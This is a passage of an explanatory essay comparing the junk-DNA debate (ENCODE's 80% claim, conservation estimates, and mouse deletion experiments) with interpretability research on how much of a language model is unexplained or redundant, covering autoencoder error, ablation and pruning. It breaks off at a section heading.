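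Kellis and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of biochemical evidence, the basis of the 80% figure. For example, GATA1, a transcription factor that developing red blood cells need, must bind to some of the sequences that control genes in those cells, but it also binds to many other sites where researchers have found no effect on any gene. They concluded that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own." They also wrote that it is "not at all simple" to establish how much of the active DNA is functional.

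The ENCODE researchers still thought that much of the genome might be functional. The genetic differences already linked to traits such as height or disease risk explained only a small part of the inherited variation in those traits, so a vast number of others with small effects probably remained to be found, and many of these could be in non-coding DNA. That is a fair point, but a mutation can have an effect even in DNA that has no function, for example by creating an unneeded binding site.

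Doolittle called the 2014 paper "a kind of semi-apology" that "wasn't really an apology". He and Brunet later gave it some credit for using more careful language. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, which ENCODE published in 2020, also uses a narrower definition, which requires a biochemical activity to have a "mechanistic role" in regulating genes or the genome. The project lists nearly a million human sequences that may regulate genes, covering 7.9% of the genome, and it calls them candidates. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, describes them as sequences that "may serve functional roles".

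Some researchers outside the field continued to repeat ENCODE's 2012 claim. *Current advances of epigenetics in periodontology from ENCODE project*, a 2021 review for specialists in gum disease, states that more than 80% of the genome was "mischaracterized" as junk.

### The case for widespread function

John Mattick, a molecular biologist who has long argued that non-coding RNA controls development, thinks the 2012 conclusion was broadly right. Mattick and Dinger (2013) spend much of *The extent of functionality in the human genome* challenging the evidence from conservation.

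To tell whether selection has preserved a sequence, biologists need to know how fast DNA changes without selection. They usually estimate this rate from the remains of ancient transposons, which they assume have no function. Mattick and Dinger call this reasoning circular. If some of the transposons are useful, they might have changed at only 45% of their positions since two species separated, while truly neutral DNA changed at 50%. Any other sequence that changed at 45% of its positions would then look neutral, even though selection had slowed its change. They add that biologists can use only transposons that are still recognizable, which are likely to be the ones that changed least.

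They also argue that the DNA controlling genes can change a great deal without losing its function, just as "*frère*" and "brother" mean the same thing but have few letters in common. They cite experiments on RET, a gene that humans share with zebrafish. The sequences that control it no longer look alike in the two species, but the human sequences still work in zebrafish. A biologist who relied on matching sequences would have missed them.

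Their positive evidence comes from transcription. Different cells transcribe different non-coding RNAs, in patterns that change as an embryo develops or a disease progresses. Mattick and Dinger think random noise is unlikely to produce such precise patterns. They write that researchers who tested these RNAs have usually found evidence of a function, and that the hundreds of published cases are enough to draw conclusions about the rest. In their view, a major function of these RNAs is to guide the proteins that alter chromatin to the right places, and a complex body may need a great deal of this guidance.

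The argument about conservation is the stronger half of their case. It shows that a lack of conservation can't prove a particular sequence useless, and both Kellis and colleagues and Doolittle and Brunet agree. It works less well against the overall estimates, because biologists have other standards of comparison. At some positions in a gene, for example, any of the four bases gives the same protein. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which much of the genome is indistinguishable from such positions and from old transposons.

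The argument from precision is weaker than it looks, because accidental transcription should also differ between cell types, which contain different transcription factors and open up different parts of their chromatin. The hundreds of RNAs with known functions also aren't a random sample, since researchers tend to study the ones that look promising.

Cooper and colleagues partly tested Mattick and Dinger's claim that transcription is a better guide to function than conservation. For each class of gene, they compared 1,000 known examples with up to 10,000 stretches of DNA of the same length from outside genes. Of the 30 features they measured, transcription and conservation separated the two groups best. Transcription is therefore useful evidence of function, but they scored each sequence by its highest level of transcription in any of 211 tissue and cell samples. A high level in at least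 one sample is a much stricter standard than any transcription at all. The test may also overstate how useful both features are, because experts are more likely to have recognized a gene that is active and conserved.

Chris Ponting and colleagues suggested in 2009 that long non-coding RNAs might contribute substantially as a group, even if each contributes so little that switching it off has no visible effect. This would explain why so many experiments find no effect. Doolittle and Brunet reply that in a lungfish the same benefit would have to be spread across up to 36 times as much DNA. New transposon copies would also need to become useful as soon as they were inserted, or the genome would contain at least some junk until they did.

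### Estimates from conservation

To estimate how much of the genome is maintained by natural selection, biologists look for sequences that have changed less than neutral DNA would. Early comparisons between humans and mice gave about 5%. In 2006 Lunter, Ponting and Hein compared humans, mice and dogs and got between 2.56% and 3.25%. Eöry and colleagues estimated 5.4% in 2010. In 2014 Rands and colleagues, including Lunter and Ponting, revised the 2006 model and raised its estimate to 8.2%.

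Kellis and colleagues report that methods that allow for recent changes in function, or use a different standard of comparison, put 12–15% of the genome under selection. They also cite studies of human populations that suggest selection on a further 4–11%. Palazzo and Gregory question one of these additions, of about 4%.

The highest of the other well-known estimates, from Pheasant and Mattick in 2007, is 20%, a quarter of ENCODE's figure. They doubled the largest of three published measures of conservation to allow for functional DNA that such measures miss.

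More recent work has stayed in the same range. In 2023 the Zoonomia Consortium compared 240 mammals and estimated that selection has preserved at least 10.7% of the human genome. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues also assumed about one tenth, so they used ten stretches of background DNA for every gene.

All these numbers are closer to a minimum than to a best guess. They leave out sequences like those that control RET, and also DNA that matters only for its length or bulk. For example, the light-sensing cells of nocturnal mammals pack their silent DNA into the middle of the nucleus, where it works as a lens. Almost any sequence could do this, so comparing sequences would reveal little evidence of the function. Like a spacer, such DNA counts as junk even though it has a function.

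### What biologists did revise

Biologists knew in the 1960s that some non-coding DNA was functional. They have since learned that functional non-coding DNA can work in surprising ways and that there is far more of it than protein-coding DNA.

Some of it consists of regulatory switches far from the genes they control. The gene *Sonic hedgehog* helps lay out an embryo's limbs. Its limb switch is about 800 base pairs long and sits about a million base pairs away, inside an intron of an unrelated gene. Mice without the switch grow severely shortened limbs. In people, changing a single base in it can produce extra fingers, because the gene turns on in the wrong part of the developing hand. ENCODE's list of candidate switches covers 7.9% of the genome, which is a rough guide to how much DNA such switches might occupy, but many of the candidates have never been tested this way.

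The best-known functional RNA may be XIST. Female mammals have two X chromosomes and males have one, so females need to avoid making twice as much of what the X encodes. One X chromosome in each female cell produces XIST, an RNA about 17,000 bases long that coats the chromosome and silences most of its genes. Female mouse embryos that inherit a broken copy of the XIST gene from their father die. Apart from some short repeats, most of XIST's sequence has changed considerably among mammals. Doolittle and Brunet ask how to count a gene like this, which is essential although only a tenth of its sequence may be conserved. Counting the whole gene as functional raises the functional share of the genome only slightly, because biologists know of few such genes.

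A few transposons have also acquired functions. Immune cells assemble their antibody genes by cutting out stretches of DNA and joining the ends. The enzyme they use for this descends from one that moved an ancient transposon around the genome, and children born without it have a severe immune deficiency.

Other transposons, which include the remains of ancient viruses, have become switches for genes. Interferon, a signal that cells release during an infection, normally turns on the gene *AIM2*, whose protein detects foreign DNA. In 2016 Edward Chuong, Nels Elde and Cédric Feschotte deleted a piece of an ancient virus next to this gene in human cells, and interferon no longer turned the gene on. The experiment is strong evidence that the sequence has a causal role, but it doesn't show that selection has maintained it.

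The genome contains thousands of related viral fragments, and most are not known to do anything. Ponting estimated in 2017 that less than 2% of all transposon sequence shows signs of selection. That is about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6% of the genome.

### Who was wrong

If selection maintains 10.7% of the genome, that is about 330 million base pairs, and only 34 million base pairs encode protein. At least nine tenths of this maintained DNA would then be non-coding, so equating non-coding DNA with useless DNA was badly wrong. The mistake was more common in textbooks and newspapers than among the biologists who proposed junk DNA.

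Their main claim, that most of the human genome is junk, has largely survived. For half of the genome to be functional, genome comparisons would have to miss more than three times as much functional DNA as they find. Mattick and Dinger's arguments allow for this, and some biologists believe it, but nobody has shown it. The transposons that make up about half of the genome still look overwhelmingly like junk.

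ENCODE's claim that 80% of the genome is functional rested on a mistaken definition of function. The critics mostly accepted the measurements, and Palazzo and Gregory used them to argue for junk DNA. The consortium would have been right to say only that 80% of the genome is biochemically active in at least one type of cell. Instead, it called this activity "function" and let people take it as a refutation of a claim about selection.

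Cooper and colleagues treat junk as the null hypothesis, so a biologist should assume a sequence has no function until there is evidence that it does. That assumption is reasonable for a stretch of DNA picked at random, since about nine in ten show no sign of selection, but it would be a poor reason to ignore a stretch that is conserved or strongly transcribed.

### Did the word "junk" delay research?

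Another complaint is that the word "junk" discouraged people from studying non-coding DNA. According to a 2021 article in *American Scientist*, nearly 99% of the genome had been classified as useless, and these sequences "were rarely studied" as a result.

Palazzo and Gregory reply that biologists were proposing functions for "junk" DNA all along. Palazzo and Kejiou list the kinds of functional non-coding DNA that researchers identified in the decades when the term was supposedly holding them back, including switches that turn genes on, switches that turn them off and the sites where DNA copying begins.

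The complaint has some basis. Orgel and Crick did warn against hunting obsessively for functions, and a young biologist could have taken that as a reason to work on something else. *Perspectives on ENCODE* also describes how little biologists knew in 2003 about specific regulatory sequences, beyond a few well-studied places in the genome. But a simpler explanation for that gap is that biologists could not search the human genome systematically for switches until they had a nearly complete sequence, and the institute launched ENCODE in the same year that the sequence appeared. The word "junk" may have put some people off, but it is hard to see how biologists could have found a million candidate switches much sooner without cheap sequencing.

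## The parts of neural networks that are unexplained or called redundant

Interpretability researchers have no agreed estimate of how much of a language model is useful. They have measured how much of a model their tools fail to capture, and how much of it they can switch off before its predictions get noticeably worse. Both amounts can be large, and either can make a network look full of junk.

### The error a sparse autoencoder leaves

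Researchers usually report a sparse autoencoder's error, the difference between the activations **x** and its copy **x̂**, as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²) / (average of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²),

where **x̄** is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 0. A copy that ignored the input and always returned the average would score 1.

Larger dictionaries of features make better copies, but Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. Joshua Engels and colleagues investigated why in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using autoencoders for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

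They tried to predict the error with a linear formula, **Bx**, where **x** is the original activation and **B** is a fixed matrix. They fitted **B** on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They think the predictable part contains features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. This part shrank as dictionaries grew.

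The unpredictable part was harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of features active at once stayed fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the autoencoder for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. They suspect that some of the error isn't a sum of features, in which case no dictionary of this kind will capture it, however large.

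The error still affects what the model does. If a researcher feeds **x̂** into the model in place of **x**, the loss rises. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back separately, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size, although nobody could interpret either part.

There is less reason to think the error is especially important for its size. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that substituting **x̂** did more damage than a random change of the same size. But the effect disappeared when other researchers used a more realistic comparison, a change in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

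### Error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's feed-forward layers with features. Their largest version for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7%.

The version with an 11.5% error matched the original model's top prediction only about half the time on a sample without the easy cases, so the low error doesn't show that the method explains about 80–90% of these models. Small errors can compound because each layer works from the output of earlier ones.

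To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts back in, so that the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original. These corrections are the error nodes in their diagrams, called attribution graphs. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. A researcher can trace a chain of features back from the output to the prompt, but has to stop at an error node.

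One score for a graph measures the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt. In one example this share was 61%, and the other 39% began at error nodes. A second score, which also counts partial explanations, was 80% for the same graph. Both scores are for a single prompt and are not averages.

The graphs that people read leave out more. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. In another example, a graph with 236 nodes scored 87% on the generous measure, and a version with 27 nodes scored 58%. The size of the unexplained part therefore depends partly on how much detail a person is willing to read.

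### What a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, divides activations differently, by what a model can put into words. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the researchers look for a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text. They average the effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to use the word from its role in one passage.

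Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

To test what this small part does, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some part of the model outside the J-space evidently tracked the language.

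In another test, the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines and broke them in about the right place. This requires some record of how many characters a line contains, but numbers appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked for the character count.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero. Scores for judging the sentiment of a text and for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the processing outside the J-space to the brain's unconscious control of posture and breathing.

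These experiments suggest that variance is a poor guide to importance. Less than a tenth of the variance carried much of what the model needed for reporting and multi-step reasoning, while the rest supported fluent writing and many simpler tasks. The rest isn't necessarily unexplained, because a sparse autoencoder may have readable features for some of it. The method also detects only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, so it probably misses some that the model can report.

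### Silencing weak neurons

The best-known recent evidence of redundancy comes from Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward layers in such a model contain many groups of neurons called experts, and a component called a router picks only a few experts to run for each token, which saves computation.

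In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.058, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

This result shows that most neurons contribute little on any one token. The selection is made afresh for each token, so a neuron that is weak on one may be among the strongest on the next, and the result doesn't show that 92.2% of neurons are useless. If a random 7.8% of an expert's neurons were kept for each token, only about three neurons in 10,000 would never have been kept after the router had sent that expert 100 tokens. Real selections aren't random, and some neurons may rarely be strong, but the 92.2% figure doesn't measure how many.

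Genes have a similar pattern of use. Many genes that a brain cell needs are switched off in a liver cell, so being inactive in the liver doesn't make a gene junk.

On a single task, researchers can silence an even larger share. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". When they fixed all the other neurons at their average activations, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference for the right verb almost perfectly. The model uses the other neurons for other tasks, such as writing code or translating.

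inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether Goodfire's result holds for other models. The group took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no router and run all their neurons on every token.

The share of neurons that a dense model needed fell as models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense families followed the same pattern:

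| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

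Judging by the counts, larger models appear to use many more neurons on each token, although the shares alone could make these models look mostly redundant. Part of the increase in the counts could come from the test itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of the loss stricter.

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert alone, a shared one that runs on every token. Once it is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. The dense models in the Gemma 3 family needed a good deal more than that, so 92.2% is not a typical figure for language models.

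The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what text Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that stays weak on ordinary text might be strong on one of these. Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe restoring reasoning with what they call double-negative activations.

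### Removing whole layers

A transformer can lose a whole layer and still work because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Without that layer's addition, the next layer still receives a list of numbers much like the one it was trained on.

Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that some open models could lose up to half of their layers before their scores on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions dropped sharply. They removed the block of consecutive layers that changed the residual stream least, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. During retraining, the remaining layers may have learned to do some of the removed layers' work, so the removed layers may have been useful even if they were replaceable.

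MMLU was one of the tests in the layer-removal experiments, and it can fail to detect serious damage. Anthropic's J-space experiments removed directions rather than layers, but they show that a model can keep its MMLU score after losing an ability that matters to most users.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also gives an example of what a model's later layers can do. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, was the top reading about 71% of the way through the layers. The second, 42, replaced it a little later, and the answer, 49, became the top reading only in the final layers. Removing a block of these layers could interrupt the calculation without affecting the model's ability to recall a fact.

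### Small models that match large ones

The C-value paradox has a rough counterpart in language models, since a model's size is an unreliable guide to its ability. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on more than four times as much text and did better on most tests. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, scored 44% on the MMLU benchmark. In 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored about 69% with 3.8 billion.

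Phi-3-mini shows that a model doesn't need 175 billion parameters to score 44% on MMLU, but this doesn't mean that about 98% of GPT-3's parameters were idle. A model can do a task inefficiently and still use all its parameters. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, while multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result takes two steps. The additions are unnecessary because the shortcut exists, but someone using the longer method will still get the wrong answer if they skip one.

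Doolittle and Brunet suggested that a lungfish might simply use DNA inefficiently. Inefficiency may be more plausible for networks, because GPT-3 and Phi-3-mini were trained differently. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on heavily filtered and synthetic text, and a model that learns from better examples may need fewer parameters to reach the same score.

The larger model may also be using its parameters for abilities that the test doesn't measure. Microsoft's report on Phi-3-mini acknowledged that the model had too little capacity to store many facts and did poorly on a trivia test. Cammarata found something similar after training versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. A test that asked only whether a picture contained a car would make the extra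 neurons look unnecessary.

A researcher would have to switch off GPT-3's parameters to find out whether they were idle. Comparing GPT-3 with another model can show only that another design would have been enough.

### Reading neurons directly

The unexplained part of a network could also shrink because researchers learn to read it. Cammarata raised this possibility in an October 2026 essay, arguing as a working hypothesis that most neurons in current language models already have a recognizable function.

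Researchers had good reason to doubt this. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a very small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

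Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B gave very different results. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found that roughly 90% had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Both the model and the tools had changed since 2023, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and what counts as one job.

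According to the essay, many of the odd cases arise because neurons pick up new jobs during training that are related to the ones they already have. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the old image model used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With a changed architecture but the same training data and size, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata concludes that the original network had learned badly in its later layers, and that this had misled researchers about neural networks in general.

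Two other studies from November 2026 support parts of the argument. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and then gave the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons do, but not all of it.

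Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for a question about a password cracker, John the Ripper, and for one about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

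Some evidence is less favourable to neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, and the features did substantially better on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features at isolating the parts of a model responsible for verb agreement. Arora's team used a different kind of feature and a different test, so the two results don't directly conflict. inneratom-ai found in two mixture-of-experts models that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but the group had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

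If Cammarata is right, much of the dark matter of sparse autoencoders is a product of the method. The output of a feed-forward layer is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, apart from a constant in some models, so a researcher who works with neurons has no equivalent of the reconstruction error **x** − **x̂** to account for. The unexplained part would then consist of the neurons that nobody can interpret, the weak activations that the descriptions don't cover, and whatever the attention heads are doing. It would shrink mostly as researchers found out what parts of the network do, without assuming that any of them do nothing.

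According to inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict a single token within the 2.9% limit. A researcher who understood each of these neurons would still have a lot of work to do to explain how they combine to produce the prediction.

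## Deletion tests and why a harmless deletion can mislead

A direct way to find out whether part of a system matters is to remove it and see what changes. Geneticists delete a stretch of DNA, raise animals without it and compare them with normal animals, usually their littermates. In ablation, interpretability researchers switch off or replace part of a network and compare its predictions with the intact network's on the same text.

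Ablation has practical advantages over deleting DNA from mice. The runs with and without the ablation use the same text and an otherwise identical network, so any difference between them comes from the ablation. Littermates differ in many other ways, so a geneticist needs enough animals to separate the effect of a deletion from ordinary variation. A mouse also grows up without the deleted DNA, which gives its body time to adjust. A network that loses a neuron in the middle of a run has no such time, although its later layers can still respond to the change.

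In both fields, the result of a deletion test depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose ablating a neuron lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6. The model's top prediction stays the same, so a test that counts correct answers shows no effect, even though the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

### What to put in place of the missing part

A researcher who deletes a neuron has to choose a number to replace its activation, because the later layers of the network still need an input there. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a large sample of text. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on some other text, picked at random.

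These methods can give very different results. Given the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation, we can calculate how far each method moves it on average. The last two columns below show this distance for two made-up neurons. One always stays near 10 (μ = 10, σ = 1), and the other equals 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest.

| Replacement | Average squared change | Neuron that stays near 10 | Neuron that is usually zero |
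|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | 101 | 1.00 |
| Mean | σ² | 1 | 0.99 |
| Resample | 2σ² | 2 | 1.98 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation have nearly the same effect on the neuron that is usually zero. For the one that stays near 10, zero ablation makes a change 101 times as large as mean ablation does. The later layers learned to work with a neuron that always supplies about 10, so removing the 10 could wreck the model's predictions even if the small variations around 10 carry no useful information. Mean ablation would then show no harm. Both results would be correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron's whole output, while mean ablation tests only whether it needs the part that varies with the text.

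Mean ablation can also give the network a value that never occurs in normal use. If a neuron is 10 on half of all tokens and zero on the other half, its average is 5, and nobody knows in advance how the later layers will respond to that. Resample ablation avoids this problem, but it can insert false information. If a prompt about Paris receives an activation from a prompt about Rome, the model may answer "Italy". The wrong answer shows that the later layers use that part's output, but the model might have answered correctly with no information from it. In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed instead using whichever constant does the least damage, so that the test counts less of the harm caused by the replacement itself.

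### Mice without gene deserts

A gene desert is a long stretch of DNA with no protein-coding genes. In *Megabase deletions of gene deserts result in viable mice*, Nóbrega, Zhu and colleagues (2004) deleted two of them from the mouse genome, one of 1,511,000 base pairs and one of 845,000. They bred mice missing a desert from both copies of the chromosome and found no differences from normal littermates in body form, fertility, growth, lifespan or various measures of general health. The genes on either side of the deserts showed only minor changes in activity.

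The two deserts contained 1,243 sequences of at least 100 base pairs that were 70% or more identical in humans and rodents. That is a low threshold, because human and mouse DNA that selection ignores is still about two-thirds identical wherever biologists can line it up. Many of the 1,243 sequences may therefore have stayed similar by chance, which would make it less surprising that deleting them did no harm.

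*Deletion of Noncoding DNA Suggests Some Sequences Are Disposable* reports that the researchers acknowledged that they could not test for every possible difference and that similar DNA elsewhere might have compensated. Their sample was also small. The Joint Genome Institute (2004), a US government laboratory involved in the work, put the deletions at 2.3 million of the mouse's 2.7 billion base pairs, less than a tenth of 1%.

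A smaller deletion did more harm. Common variants in a stretch of human chromosome 9, within the region called 9p21, raise the risk of coronary artery disease, although that stretch has no protein-coding genes. In 2010 Axel Visel and colleagues deleted the matching 70,000 base pairs from mice. The mice were viable, but more of them died than normal, both during development and as adults. Two nearby genes that restrain cell division were much less active in their hearts, and muscle cells from their aortas multiplied excessively in culture.

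A deletion's size is evidently a poor guide to its effect, since the larger desert was more than 20 times as long as the stretch Visel's team deleted. Visel's team also knew from human genetics to examine the heart and blood vessels, while Nóbrega's team had no such clue about the deserts.

Even for 9p21, the result of a deletion depends on the condition of the mice. *Deletion of the murine ortholog of human 9p21.3 locus promotes atherosclerosis* reports that losing the region worsened the disease in mice that already had very high cholesterol. In *Myocardial infarction activates the 9p21.3 orthologous locus expression*, Kettunen, Slita and colleagues (2025) gave mice heart attacks and followed them for five days or four weeks. In normal mice, the heart attack increased production of an RNA from the region. But mice without the region responded to the heart attack much as normal mice did,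 so a researcher who had run only this test might have called the region dispensable.

### Scrambling the genomes of human cells

Testing a whole genome by deleting one stretch at a time would take far too long. In 2025 Jonas Koeppel and colleagues published a way to rearrange human DNA in bulk. They inserted a short target sequence into repetitive DNA at up to 1,697 places in a line of human cells. They then switched on an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA at these targets. The enzyme deleted, flipped and moved the DNA between them, producing more than 100 very large rearrangements per cell.

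The researchers followed the cells over time to see which rearrangements lasted. Shorter rearrangements and those that avoided essential genes were more likely to last. In 29 colonies, each grown from a single scrambled cell, deletions changed the activity of genes within the deleted regions but not of genes nearby. In the same year, Sudarshan Pinglay and colleagues published a related method that creates thousands of rearrangements and records gene activity in the same cells.

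Human cells can survive so much scrambling, which fits the view that most of the genome is junk. But a cell in a dish only has to stay alive and divide, so this test can't detect the loss of DNA that matters only for other jobs, such as building a brain or fighting an infection. Many cultured cell lines also carry extra copies of some chromosomes, which could compensate for a deletion, and flipping or moving a stretch of DNA leaves its sequence largely intact.

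### Ultraconserved DNA

Some harmless deletions are surprising because the DNA looks essential. Humans and rodents last shared an ancestor about 80 million years ago, yet 481 stretches of at least 200 base pairs are identical in humans, mice and rats. Biologists call them ultraconserved. Most encode no protein, and many of those work as enhancers, which raise a gene's activity in particular tissues.

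Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, removed four ultraconserved elements, 222 to 731 base pairs long, each from a separate line of mice. To improve their chance of seeing an effect, they chose elements that worked as enhancers in mouse embryos and lay near genes whose loss or disruption causes serious defects.

The mice were born in the expected numbers, grew normally and had litters of normal size. The team followed eight males and eight females from each line, and none died within 25 weeks. Blood tests showed only a few small differences. Diane Dickel, a genomicist who later repeated the work with other deletions, told Scientific American that "those mice should have been dead" (*"Dark Matter" DNA Influences Brain Development*).

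Some of these checks could detect only large effects. For the general examination of organs and tissues, the team sent two males and two females from each line. If a deletion caused a defect in one mouse in five, there was a 41% chance that none of the four would have it. One mouse had a single kidney, so the team examined more of that line and found two such animals among about 100, compared with none among 30 normal littermates. These counts don't establish whether the deletion caused the defect, because even if 2% of normal mice had it, a group of 30 would have no cases more than half the time.

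Natural selection can act on much smaller effects than any such experiment can detect. Suppose 90% of normal pups survive and a deletion lowers this to 89%. By the usual statistical standards, a laboratory would need about 15,000 mice in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the smallest drop that selection can act on is about 0.01 percentage points, from 90% to 89.99%. Detecting that would take about 140 million mice in each group.

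Ahituv and colleagues wrote that deleting the enhancers might have effects that appear outside the laboratory or over a longer time, and that other enhancers might have compensated for the missing ones. But they had ruled out the idea that these sequences are so well conserved because a mouse can't live without them.

Dickel, Ypsilanti and colleagues ran another deletion test on four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*, a gene needed for brain development. They deleted the enhancers one at a time and in pairs, and the mice were again viable and fertile (*Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development*, 2018). But nearly all the deletions caused neurological or growth abnormalities. The team found these partly by examining the brain regions where each enhancer is normally active (Berkeley Lab, *The Paradox of Ultraconserved Enhancers*, 2021).

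In *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned*, Elnitski and Ovcharenko (2018) report some large effects, including up to 15% lower body mass in some mouse lines and, in one case, a 62% loss of a type of brain cell. In 2007, Ahituv's team had deleted an ultraconserved sequence next to the same gene and found no apparent abnormality in the mice's brains. A laboratory mouse can evidently live and breed with a noticeably abnormal brain, so survival and fertility are very weak tests of whether a brain enhancer does anything.

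Dickel's results explain why selection conserves these enhancers, but not why it conserves every base. In *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation*, Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2021) changed 2%, 5% or 20% of the ultraconserved bases in 23 enhancers and tested them in mouse embryos. For 19 of the 23, at least one altered version still worked normally at about 11 days of development.

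The team then took nine of the altered versions that had passed, each with 5% of its bases changed, and retested them about three days later in development. Two were slightly weaker, and two no longer worked at all in one part of the nervous system. Based on the first test alone, all nine changes would have seemed harmless.

### Tests that are too easy

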